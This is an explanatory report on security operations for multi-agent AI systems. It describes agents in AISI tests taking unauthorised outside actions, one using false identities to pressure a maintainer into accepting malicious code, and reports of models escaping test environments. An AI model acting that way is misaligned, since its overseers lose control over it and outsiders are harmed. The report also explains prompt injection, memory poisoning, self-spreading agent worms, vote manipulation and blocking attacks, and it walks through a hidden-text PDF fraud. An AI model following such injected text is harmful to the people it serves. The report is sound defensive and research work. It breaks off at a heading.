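# Security operations for multi-agent AI systems that adversaries may manipulate

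## What a security operations centre does, and what changes when it defends groups of AI agents

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computer systems, investigate alerts and respond to attacks. Many organisations now also use AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling a tool or sending a message, to pursue a task. In a multi-agent system, the outputs of two or more agents affect one another. For example, one agent might read incoming mail, another look up records and a third decide what to do. Defending such a system is a new kind of job for a SOC because an adversary can attack it using only text. A paragraph in an email may steer the agent that reads it and, through that agent, the others. The adversary doesn't have to alter software or steal a password, so most of a SOC's tools, which look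 for altered software and misused accounts, may miss the attack.

### The conventional SOC

A widely used handbook, MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), describes the security operations centre (SOC) as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. The SOC works from logs, the records that computers, network equipment and cloud services write each time someone signs in, a program starts or a connection goes out. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers these records and raises an alert when they match a suspicious pattern. One failed sign-in is not suspicious by itself, but forty failed sign-ins on forty accounts from one address, followed by a success, probably mean that somebody is guessing passwords.

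Network logs miss much of what happens inside a laptop or server, so SOCs also install endpoint monitoring software on these machines to look for malware, missing patches and unauthorised programs. Other tools build a baseline of what each user normally does. If an accounts clerk who keeps office hours downloads 4,000 files at three in the morning, that departure from the baseline is worth investigating even if there is no malware.

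The analyst then has to decide which alerts matter. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of Special Publication 800-61, the incident response guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets. It defines an incident more narrowly, as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, harms or imminently threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that violates the law or security policy. Triage means checking that an incident has really occurred and estimating how severe and urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues warn against working through incidents in order of arrival and suggest weighing, among other factors, how critical the affected asset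 is, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation can recover.

Many SOCs keep playbooks, which are written steps for people to follow under pressure when a common type of incident occurs. In a ransomware playbook, the analyst's steps might be to disconnect the infected machine, copy its disk as evidence and reset the accounts that used it.

The 2012 edition of SP 800-61 arranged all this work in a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and usually over within a day or two. By 2025 they had become frequent, and recovery often took weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues replaced the circle with six functions from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework:

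- Govern: set the strategy, the policy and the lines of authority.
- Identify: understand the organisation's current risks, and collect improvements.
- Protect: put safeguards in place.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks.
- Respond: act on the incidents found.
- Recover: restore the affected assets and operations.

The first three are mostly preparation, and the last three are the response itself. Lessons feed into all six at any time, without waiting for a meeting at the end. The 2025 revision also gives far less instruction on carrying out each step, on the grounds that such details now change too quickly for a static publication. A SOC that wants to know how to contain a misled AI agent will therefore find the right headings but little guidance under them.

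### A group of agents, and the text that steers it

In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), with partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, published guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, it covers systems in which several agents work together, each with its own language model, inputs, tools, permissions, outside data sources and memory.

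In this invented example, an insurer's claims office has five agents. A mail reader opens incoming email and attachments. A document retriever fetches the policy and earlier correspondence. A planner acts as the orchestrator, dividing each task and assigning the parts to the other agents. A payments agent can send money, and a correspondence agent writes to claimants. The office handles 20,000 runs a day, where a run is one execution of the system on one task, from the first input to the last action. All five agents share one memory, where they keep notes for later runs, such as a repair shop's new address.

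The tools are mostly ordinary programs: a search over the document archive, a connection to the bank, a mail server. An agent's model produces a request, and the software around the model carries it out. Delegation means passing on a task together with some authority to act, as when the planner gives the payments agent an approved claim and permission to pay it.

Two open protocols can carry this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. An MCP server lists its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes, and the model reads this list to choose a tool. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a card describing its skills, and other agents send it tasks and get back messages and results. Both protocols let the receiver check who is calling,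 but they cannot establish that the text of an authenticated message is truthful.

That gap matters because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it works on as text, with no dependable barrier between the two. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an adversary's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Suppose a repair invoice arrives at the invented claims office containing an instruction to record new bank details for a well-known repair shop. If the mail reader writes those details into the shared memory, it has become a manipulated agent, meaning one that acts on an adversary's instructions while its software and credentials remain intact. A week later, the payments agent may use those details when paying an honest customer's claim and send the money to a thief.

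### Four assumptions that weaken

Robert Saul runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services. In an abstract for a NIST workshop talk (2026), he argued that every phase of the older four-phase life cycle needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. This broad claim is easier to assess by taking the assumptions behind conventional practice one at a time.

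| Assumption | Why it usually serves a SOC well | What happens with a manipulated agent |
|---|---|---|
| A compromise leaves malicious code or a stolen account | Scanners can find the code, and sign-in records can expose the account | The hostile sentence sits in an email or a memory note, and the agent acts under its own valid account |
| The same input gives the same behaviour | Investigators can repeat the attack on a test machine and watch it work | The model may respond differently the second time |
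| The compromised unit is one machine | Responders can disconnect it | False information may already have reached other agents through messages, memory or delegated tasks |
| Restoring a clean image restores the system | The image replaces whatever software the attacker changed | The attacker changed no software, and the restored agents read the same poisoned memory |

According to TechInformed, the agencies' 2026 guidance describes the problem with the first assumption as a "confused deputy" scenario, in which someone with few privileges manipulates a trusted agent into doing what that person could not do directly. The action runs under the agent's identity, so the audit log may look legitimate and detection may come late. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, which more than 400 people attended,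 similarly concluded that network, endpoint and identity monitoring may fail to capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised agent actions. This is practitioners' judgement, not a measurement of how often such attacks get past a well-run SOC.

Manipulating an agent resembles invoice fraud, which security teams have seen before. When a clerk pays a forged invoice, the adversary has deceived the clerk without compromising the clerk's computer or account. The clerk can usually tell an investigator which letter was convincing, but an agent's explanation after the event is much weaker evidence because the model generates a new one whenever someone asks.

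The second assumption matters most to investigators. Workshop participants pointed out that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Suppose the hostile invoice in the invented claims office fools the mail reader one time in five. An investigator who feeds it to the agent three times, in independent trials, will see nothing wrong about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Three clean trials would normally be reassuring, but here they would provide almost no evidence about whether the invoice caused the false note. The investigator therefore needs a record of what the agent read and did during the incident.

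The participants doubted that disconnecting a single machine would stop an agent, because an agent can reach several tools and connected services. Containment is harder in a group, where false information can remain after the agent that first took it in has stopped. The claims office starts about 14 runs a minute if work arrives evenly through the day. If a false note goes undiscovered for an hour, about 830 more runs start in that time, and any of them might read it. According to MeriTalk, participants also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may move faster than human responders.

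Conventional guidance prepares responders for the failure of the fourth assumption better than the table suggests. Nelson and colleagues give data backups a high priority and note that they can be particularly important when an incident affects the integrity or availability of data, so responders already know they may have to restore data as well as programs. The difficulty with agent memory is choosing what to restore. A false note about bank details looks much like a true one, and a backup from the previous night may contain both. Restoring a backup old enough to predate the false note also loses the true notes made since.

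### What carries over

A manipulated agent does outward harm through its actions, which leave ordinary traces. A payment appears in the bank's records, an outgoing message appears in the mail log, and a call to a cloud service is made under some credential. Analysts can therefore still use identity, network and cloud logs to establish what happened, even when those logs cannot show why. The SOC must add a way to trace each action back to the text that prompted it.

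Least privilege, the rule that each account should have only the access its work requires, applies to agents unchanged and is arguably more valuable for them. The mail reader in the claims office reads strangers' letters all day and doesn't need access to the bank connection. If it has no such access, a hostile letter, however clever, must mislead a second agent before any money moves. The agencies' guidance treats agents as identities to govern like any others. TechInformed interprets this as applying existing zero-trust security (checking every request, wherever it comes from) rather than adding a separate layer of controls for AI.

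Permissions offer limited protection, though. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* observes that an account can have permission to use a tool while the task does not authorise every use of it. For instance, a purchasing agent may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. The payments agent in the claims office is a harder case because its job is to pay claims. An access rule that only allows it to make payments will not distinguish honest payments from fraudulent ones.

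The chain of command needs little change either. Nelson and colleagues advise that an incident policy name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down technology, and note that senior leadership may keep that decision when a critical service is at stake. They also give lawyers, press officers and the owners of affected systems a part in the response. For the claims office, somebody must decide in advance whether the night-shift analyst may stop the payments agent, and how much disruption to customers awaiting payment is acceptable. In his slides for the NIST workshop, Saul (2026) similarly recommends that teams work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

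The formal definition of an incident still applies to groups of AI agents. It covers damage to the integrity of information without lawful authority, whether or not malware or stolen passwords are involved. A false bank detail in the agents' shared memory therefore counts as an incident.

### The October 2026 key practices

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary "key practices" for incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs US agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term does not indicate how capable the systems are. The practices are nevertheless intended for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, and CISA singled out unreleased systems with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA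 issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That summer, several AI companies had said that their models had escaped test environments.

It centres on a new term, the "SI control incident". According to Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, this occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. The agencies therefore count actions as instructed if they result from a prompt injection or a backdoor deliberately planted in the model. The invented mail reader that records a thief's bank details followed an instruction, so its conduct alone is not an SI control incident.

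Eurasia Review cites tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026 as a real example of uninstructed action. Agents working on a cybersecurity challenge took unauthorised actions in the outside world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure doesn't show how often deployed products misbehave. The tests matter for the definition because no outsider told the agents to do any of this.

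NIST's scheme classifies attacks by an adversary separately. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the May workshop, proposed two categories. In the first, AI is the target of a security attack, such as prompt injection or data poisoning. In the second, AI causes harm through misuse or malfunction. A manipulated group of agents belongs in the first category, as a cybersecurity incident.

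Much of the October document is useful to its defenders all the same. Green's account goes through its five stages:

- Prepare: limit agents' access to what their tasks need, assess risks before starting, and build the means to stop an agent quickly.
- Detect: define each agent's permitted scope, monitor both the model and the machines around it, and keep agents away from the monitors and logs.
- Respond: preserve evidence, shut down the affected activity, and look for similar agents with the same problem.
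- Recover: rebuild from verified copies, and restart only once the controls demonstrably work.
- Report: notify affected parties, meet legal duties to inform the government, and share lessons.

Hardly any of this depends on why an agent went wrong, but one item in the monitoring stage directly concerns manipulation. The agencies advise operators to assume that the outputs they monitor may contain exploits aimed at the monitor. If a SOC uses a language model to read other models' messages, an adversary can try to manipulate that model too.

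The line between instructed and uninstructed actions may be harder to draw in practice than in theory. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises a BleepingComputer article, sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, which argues that investigators usually don't know an agent's intent when an incident breaks. They have an identity, a set of permissions and a list of actions. This objection is especially strong for groups of agents. Suppose the planner in the claims office approves a strange payment because of a note that the mail reader wrote days earlier under an adversary's influence. The planner's action is instructed on a plain reading of the definition, since its source is adversarial. But nobody can know that until someone has traced the note back to the hostile letter, and the SOC has to start work before then.

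Ariel Parnes, chief operating officer of the security vendor Mitiga, makes a different complaint in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), arguing that the guidance leaves the victims of rogue agents dangerously exposed. This is only partly fair. According to Green, the agencies tell operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders. But that help comes from the operator, and a victim of an unknown agent may have no operator to call. BeyondTrust's expert also praised the treatment of identity as the strongest part of the guidance, though the word seldom appears there. Both critics work for companies that sell security products, which is a reason to check their claims against the document but not to dismiss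 them.

### The planned revision of SP 800-61

No guidance yet covers manipulated agents directly. NIST set out its plans in Internal Report 8621, which summarises the May workshop and warns that traditional life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. MeriTalk reports that NIST intends to update SP 800-61 and is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, presumably including attacks on groups of agents, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans to examine whether its guidance on logs should cover provenance and forensic evidence from AI systems, and to form a group of developers and evaluators on monitoring and containing agents. The road map contains no deadlines.

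How much of SP 800-61 needs rewriting is an open question inside NIST. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026), who is the current revision's lead author, asked the workshop which actual incidents would motivate new guidance. He also separated incidents in which AI is the target from those in which it helps an attacker, for example by writing better phishing emails. A SOC can handle those emails like any other phishing. The case for changing the guideline therefore rests on incidents in which AI is the target, and to be persuasive it would need to show where the existing procedures failed.

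The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has already published an *AI Incident Response Framework* (March 2026). It includes a chart of responsibilities within a SOC and sample playbooks for incidents such as training data poisoning and prompt injection.

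## How adversaries manipulate groups of agents

Official guidance on manipulated agents is still at the planning stage, but researchers have published many attacks on groups of agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on the subject. (The title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of structured survey common in security research.) Of these works, 115 had passed peer review or gathered at least ten citations, and the other 82 mostly present newer, less established ideas. The survey describes every attack by where the adversary starts, which connections between agents the attack crosses, and what finally fails.

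### From the adversary's position to the harm

Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions for an adversary. An outside adversary controls only content or services that the agents read, such as a web page or an emailed invoice. A user-level adversary has legitimate access, such as a customer account, and sends requests like any other customer. A member adversary controls one or more of the agents, such as a supplier's agent that joined over A2A. An infrastructure adversary controls something the whole group depends on, such as the memory store, the message router or the monitoring system. A conventional SOC is probably best prepared for infrastructure adversaries, because they usually need malicious code or stolen credentials to get in.

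An attack from any of these positions must cross at least one of six interfaces. The examples in the table come from the invented claims office.

| Interface | What happens there | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Text, files, users or new agents enter the system | A claimant's email arrives with an attachment |
| Message transfer | One agent's output reaches another agent | The mail reader sends the planner a summary |
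| State propagation | Stored information affects a later run or another agent | The payments agent reads a note from last week |
| Authority transfer and action | A message, note or decision leads an agent to use a tool or credential | The planner tells the payments agent to pay |
| Collective commitment | Several agents' outputs become one decision | Three agents vote on a large claim, if the office adds such a rule |
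| Detection and intervention | Controls watch the other five interfaces and act on them | A monitor holds a suspicious payment |

The survey groups the resulting failures into seven families. Influence may spread beyond the agent where it entered, which Yang and colleagues call a containment failure. Agents that should supply independent evidence may stop being independent. The group may reach a corrupted decision, or drift from the goal its operator set. Private information may reach an agent that has no right to it. Authority granted for one purpose may have effects outside that purpose. Finally, the service may stop. There is little evidence on goal drift and attacks on shared resources, and much more on the spread of influence and corrupted decisions.

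One attack can cause several of these failures in turn. Hostile text might spread, persist in memory, sway a group decision and finally reach an agent with real authority. Yang and colleagues assembled that sequence from separate papers and don't claim that any single study has demonstrated all of it.

### Testing whether the group matters

An attack on a group of agents may not depend on their interaction. If a hostile email makes the mail reader produce a false summary, it might work just as well with the other four agents switched off. Yang and colleagues therefore ask what happens to the failure when the interaction is removed. The researcher measures how often an attack succeeds against the full group, then repeats it without the relevant connection, for instance by giving one agent the whole job or by removing the shared memory.

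- If 30% of the attacks still succeed, the group has merely inherited one agent's weakness.
- If success falls to 10%, the interaction amplified the attack. Interaction can also amplify an attack's reach, persistence or damage.
- If success falls to zero, the failure arises only from the combination. Some attacks split a harmful instruction into fragments that each look harmless. To isolate this effect, Arif and colleagues tested the fragments one at a time and then together.

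This test doesn't work for some failures. Collusion takes at least two agents, so a researcher who removes the second one can no longer measure it. The researcher has to keep the group and change how its members are connected, for example by closing a channel or changing who can use it.

A SOC can fix an inherited weakness in the agent that has it, but an amplified one may call for changes to the connections between agents. Yang and colleagues point out that interaction doesn't always make a system less secure. The second agent may refuse what the first one accepted.

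### Spread from agent to agent

To spread, hostile text must displace the real task of the agent that reads it and get into that agent's output, so that the next agent reads it too. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave an early demonstration. It used small office-style systems in which one agent read an email, PDF or web page and passed its work to others with roles such as strategist, summariser and editor. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

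The experiment compared an attack that copied itself from agent to agent with a simpler one that only made the first agent pass on a single harmful command. For scams, malware links and manipulated content, a trial counted as a success if the last agent produced the harmful output while concealing the hostile text. When all agents could see the full message history, self-copying raised the success rate by about 14% with GPT-4o and by 209% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the history from its predecessors, the self-copying attack's success rate was about 20% lower, but its advantage was greater because the simpler attack rarely got past the second agent.

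Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that met in random pairs and talked. Starting from one compromised agent, the text reached all ten agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average. In the largest town, with five times as many agents, it took about 11 turns, a little over twice as long. The researchers infected the first agent by overwriting its instructions, so the simulation measured how the text spread, not how hard it was to compromise the first agent.

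*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people use to run personal AI agents. These agents join chat channels and can execute commands on their owner's computer. Each agent loads a configuration file at every start and, in the default setup, can edit that file. The attacker persuades an agent to add hostile instructions to the file. These instructions make the agent carry out an action whenever it restarts and pass the instructions on to agents it meets in shared channels.

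The researchers tried three routes: a link to a web page, a poisoned add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, and a direct message containing the instructions themselves. They tested each route with three kinds of harmful action and five models, running 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in all. A trial succeeded only if the instructions entered the file, the action ran after a restart, and the agent then passed the attack on when given a harmless prompt. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials. The rate varied widely by model, from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5, and no model was reliably resistant.

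The 63% success rate comes from trials that allowed up to three attempts, each of up to eight conversational turns. On the first attempt alone, success averaged 46% across the five models. A defender who tests an agent with one hostile message may therefore overestimate its resistance to manipulation.

Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops from agent to agent. Attacks that travelled as a link or an add-on kept their exact wording, and succeeded in 86% of hops for links and 96% for add-ons. Text that each model had to rewrite succeeded in 74% of hops because the wording weakened along the way, as when a coordinator's directive became a peer's suggestion. If every hop had the same independent chance of success, about 82% of attacks would get through five hops at the add-on rate and 22% at the rewriting rate.

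Some agents passed on an attack that did them no visible harm. With Kimi-K2.5, the instructions entered the file in 65% of trials and the agent spread them in 55%, but the harmful action ran in only 48%. A security operations centre (SOC) that sees a blocked command might conclude that its defences worked, while the agent keeps passing the attack to others.

The paper then projects an epidemic across 40,000 agents. If each infected agent meets *k* others per cycle and infects each with probability *p*, and operators clean up a share *g* of infected agents per cycle, the share infected eventually settles at:

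1 − [−ln(1 − *g*)] / ln(1 + *kp*)

With five contacts, the 40% success rate of the most resistant model and 5% of infections cleaned up per cycle, the formula gives about 95%. By the same formula, the outbreak dies out only if *kp* is smaller than *g*/(1 − *g*), so with five contacts and a 40% success rate, operators would have to clean more than two-thirds of the infected agents every cycle. These estimates come from a rather pessimistic mathematical model. It assumes that all agents are equally connected and that every contact succeeds at the laboratory rate, which took up to three attempts to reach. The researchers also scripted the first infection in this experiment, and all their agents ran on one machine in an isolated network.

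An adversary's options also depend largely on what the agents can do. If the agents in an office cannot edit their own instructions, an adversary cannot exploit that ability. The adversary may still be able to do something similar if the agents write notes that other agents later treat as instructions.

### Persistence in shared memory

Agents with long-term memory usually look up past cases that resemble the current one. In a common design, the software finds the *k* stored requests most similar to the new one and adds them, with their reasoning, to the model's prompt as worked examples. A false record can therefore have no effect for weeks, until someone makes a similar request.

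*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user with no access to an agent's memory store gets the agent to write a false record there itself. For example, an attacker could ask a hospital agent that looks up prescriptions a normal question about patient A, adding an explanation that A's data is now filed under patient B. The agent reasons from this false premise, and the system stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats the request with less and less of the explanation, while the stored examples keep steering the agent to the same false reasoning. Eventually the memory holds an ordinary-looking question about A next to reasoning that leads to B's records. When someone later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves that example and may return B's prescription.

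The researchers tested three kinds of agent: one that shops on a simulated website, one that queries two real sets of hospital records, and one that answers multiple-choice questions. All used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to inject a record succeeded, and the agent later followed the attacker's reasoning in 76.8% of cases.

This result depends heavily on two assumptions: that all users share one memory, and that the agent decides what to store partly from the feedback of the user, here the attacker. Giving each user a separate memory would close the direct route, although Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could still hijack an account. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also objects that MINJA was tested in largely idealised or controlled settings, and sets out to vary the conditions to see which ones the attack depends on. The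 98.2% is best read as evidence that the attack can work under favourable conditions.

MINJA also tests single agents, with one user affecting another through the agent's memory. In the claims office, one agent writes the note and a different agent reads it. The attack should work there too, since the reading agent is even less likely to know where the note came from, but Dong and colleagues didn't test that case.

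The older town experiment tested whether an infection would persist across a real group of agents. Each agent retrieved only three memories at a time, chosen by how recent, relevant and important they were. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the hostile text an average rating of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added a sentence aimed at the rating model, the rating rose to 10 and the infection spread through the town. The adversary had to manipulate how memories were ranked as well as the agents, which suggests that the software that chooses which memories to retrieve also needs protection.

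In the OpenClaw tests, hostile instructions that had reached the configuration file were still there after five restarts in all 90 trials, and no agent corrected its own file. The harmful action ran after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route, so a single restart with no odd behavior is weak evidence that a suspect agent is safe.

### Authority gained through delegation

A multi-agent system may give dangerous permissions only to agents that never read outside content. An adversary can still reach those agents if they exchange work with an agent that does read it. In control-flow hijacking, the adversary's text influences which agent acts next and what it does. Yang and colleagues trace one case from Jha and colleagues' test set. In that case, trusted agents relay outside content as part of their work, and it reaches an agent that can run code or send email.

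A local check at each step may find nothing wrong. The reading agent is allowed to read the document, the orchestrator is allowed to assign a task based on the reading agent's report, and the coding agent is allowed to accept tasks from the orchestrator. The violation can be seen only by tracing the task back to its origin and finding that a stranger wrote it. Information about the task's origin, purpose and scope gets lost along the way, often because an agent left it out of a summary. This is a confused deputy problem with several deputies in a row.

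The survey gives no success rates for control-flow hijacking, but two of the experiments already described measured parts of the mechanism. In Lee and Tiwari's data-theft trials, no single agent could do the whole job, so the adversary needed one to read the hostile text, a second to fetch customer records and a third to write code that sent them out. With three agents and a fully shared message history, the self-copying attack did better than the simple one. As the group grew, the simple attack overtook it, by 8.48% on average. The researchers think the self-copying attack fell behind because each agent had to copy the text correctly as well as do its share of the theft. Long chains of delegation are therefore difficult for the adversary too, or at least they were with 2024 models.

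OpenClaw's marketplace add-ons offer cleaner evidence that agents resist an attack less when it arrives by an apparently valid route. An add-on's instructions carry less authority than the agent's main configuration file, but they can direct the agent to edit that file, which gives the hostile text the file's authority. When Zhang and colleagues kept the harmful actions the same and changed only how they arrived, this route succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 51% for web links and 55% for direct messages. The gap was clearest in GLM-5, where links and direct messages each worked 39% of the time and add-ons worked 90%. However, the researchers had installed the add-ons beforehand, so the 82% doesn't account for the difficulty of getting a poisoned add-on onto a victim's machine.

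### Manipulating votes and consensus

Some systems ask several agents to debate or vote, on the theory that a mistake by one won't fool the rest. Suppose three agents in the claims office check each large claim, and each wrongly approves a fraudulent one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority approves a fraudulent claim 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But if all three consult the same poisoned note, they may well all approve a fraudulent claim, and the vote then provides little more protection than a single agent.

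An adversary can attack a vote by controlling voters or by controlling what the voters read. For controlled voters, a classical result in distributed computing is that a group of *n* members can reach reliable agreement despite *f* members that behave arbitrarily only if *f* is smaller than *n*/3. Seven agents can tolerate two malicious members but not three. Once the limit is crossed, agreement is no longer guaranteed, though an attack may still fail. Staying below the limit doesn't prove that the group is safe, because the result covers only agreement among honest members, who can agree on something false.

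In *Lying with Truths*, by Hu and colleagues (2026), as Yang and colleagues describe it, the adversary's agents exploit this by making reports that are individually true but lead the group to a misleading belief. In the claims office, a manipulated member might report that a customer bought the policy two months ago, that the repair shop recently changed hands and that a similar claim last year was fraudulent. All of this could be true of an honest customer. Checking each message for false statements would find nothing, because the harm comes from which facts the member selects.

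Yang and colleagues report no success rates for this attack. Corrupted group decisions are among the most common failures in security tests of multi-agent systems, but many of those tests use synthetic tasks with predefined roles, and some use deception games such as Among Us or Werewolf. Players in these games know that some of them have been assigned to deceive the others, so an approval process in which nobody expects deception may be more or less vulnerable. Agents that share a model, a set of instructions or a document search can also make the same mistake without colluding, so unanimous wrong votes don't prove that an adversary coordinated them.

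### Contagious blocking

An adversary may simply want to stop the service. Zhou, Li and colleagues (*CORBA*, 2025) studied an attack that keeps an agent repeating a useless response while passing the same instruction to every agent it can reach. The requests can look harmless, which makes them harder for a model's safety training to catch. The repetition also uses up paid computing time.

The researchers built groups of three, five and ten agents with two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and ran ten trials in each setting. They started the attack at a randomly chosen agent and measured the share of agents that ended up blocked. For comparison, they ran an older attack that told agents to repeat their last action many times and ask others to do the same. The results for groups of ten were as follows.

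| Model | AutoGen, CORBA | AutoGen, older attack | Camel, CORBA | Camel, older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 52% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 44% | 54% | 53% |

If the attack had blocked only the agent where it started, the figure would have been 10%. Every result is well above that, so blocking does spread. The evidence that CORBA is better than the older attack is weaker. CORBA made no useful difference with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in an AutoGen group of five agents using that model, it blocked 22% while the older attack blocked 74%.

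The layout of the group also affected how many agents CORBA blocked and how quickly. In a separate test of five layouts, it blocked 92% to 98% of agents in a star, where one central agent is connected to all the others, and peaked after about four turns. In a chain, it blocked 78% to 88% and peaked after six or seven turns. The claims office resembles a star because the planner assigns everyone's work, so a SOC should expect a blocking attack that reaches the planner to stop the whole office fairly quickly.

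The models in this experiment are old, and the groups did no real work with deadlines or waiting customers, so the percentages can't be converted into hours of lost service. Yang and colleagues (2026) still cite CORBA as the main direct evidence for this kind of failure and describe systematic evidence on resource exhaustion as limited.

### How the field measures these attacks

Yang and colleagues also audited 44 works whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. The results suggest caution about nearly any headline number in this area.

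In 42 of the 44 tests, the group's membership is fixed in advance. In the other two, agents can create a limited number of new agents under the same administrator. A real deployment may connect to a supplier's agent and drop it a few days later, and these tests provide almost no evidence of how well a group handles such changes. Open membership also undermines voting guarantees. A group of seven agents can tolerate two malicious members, but if the adversary can add two more, four of the nine are malicious and the guarantee no longer holds.

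Few of the works run the comparison that would show whether the group matters. Of the 21 that test inherited or amplified effects, only six compare the group with a single agent. The other 15 establish that an attack works on a group, which is useful to know, but it might have worked equally well on one agent. Where no sensible single-agent version exists, 12 of 36 works vary the relation between the agents and the remaining 24 don't clearly do so. (Some works fall into both sets.)

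Thirteen of the audited works calculate an "attack success rate", but they count different events. The experiments described above have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues counted trials in which three separate things all happened, Dong and colleagues counted later requests on which the agent followed the attacker's reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues counted blocked agents. The figures of 63%, 76.8% and 79% can't be meaningfully ranked, because a single successful trial in one experiment corresponds to several blocked agents in another.

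A detailed record can show that a hostile message arrived before a harmful action without showing that the message caused it. An explicit graph of which events depended on which would help establish the cause. Twenty of the 44 works examine full traces, but only one of those reports such a graph. Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the run without the suspected step. They also warn that an attack's success in a test doesn't show that it is common in practice. Showing that requires evidence from outside the laboratory.

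### An attack path through the claims office

Several of these mechanisms can combine in the invented claims office. As in the earlier example, a thief wants payments for a well-known repair shop to go to a new bank account. This time the thief files a small claim and attaches a PDF repair estimate. The PDF contains text that a person looking at the page can't see, which presents the change of account as a payment rule.

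1. The PDF enters with the claim, as thousands of others do. The thief is an outside adversary who controls nothing except this content.
2. The mail reader summarises the PDF and includes the rule. The summary doesn't mention that the rule came from a claimant.
3. The mail reader saves the summary in shared memory for later runs. The rule now looks like office policy.
4. Four days later an honest customer claims for a repair at that shop. The planner correctly approves the claim and delegates the payment. The payments agent looks up the shop, finds the rule and sends the money to the thief.

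The attack has passed through admission, state propagation and the transfer of authority. Containment failed because the text took effect far from the agent that first read it, and authorisation failed because the thief, a claimant whose own claim may have been rejected days ago, ended up setting payment policy. Yet the mail reader was allowed to write notes, the planner was right to approve someone else's claim, and the payments agent was allowed to pay.

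A modest chance of success is enough for the thief, as some invented rates show. Suppose the hidden text gets into 20% of the mail reader's summaries, and half of those summaries plant a rule in memory. Each PDF then has a 10% chance of planting the rule. If the thief sends ten PDFs and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Suppose the shop appears in 20 of the office's 20,000 daily runs, and the payments agent follows the rule in 60% of those 20. A planted rule then diverts about 12 payments a day until somebody removes it.

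To remove the interaction between agents, the office's security team has a single agent read the PDF and make the payment, with no memory between runs. The hidden text fools this agent 20% of the time, twice the rate per PDF in the full office. But each success diverts only one payment and ends with the run, so a PDF causes 0.2 diverted payments on average, compared with 1.2 in the full office on the first day alone (10% of 12). The group would therefore look safer than the single agent in an evaluation that measured only attack success per PDF.

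The team can then restore all five agents and switch off only the mail reader's ability to write to shared memory. If the later thefts stop, one bad summary was causing them through shared memory.

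## Deciding which attacks to prepare for

A SOC can write and rehearse playbooks for perhaps five attacks on its agents, far fewer than the research literature describes. To choose them, the team needs to know which attacks adversaries already attempt, which have worked against real products, and which could seriously damage its own system.

### Prompt injections on the public web

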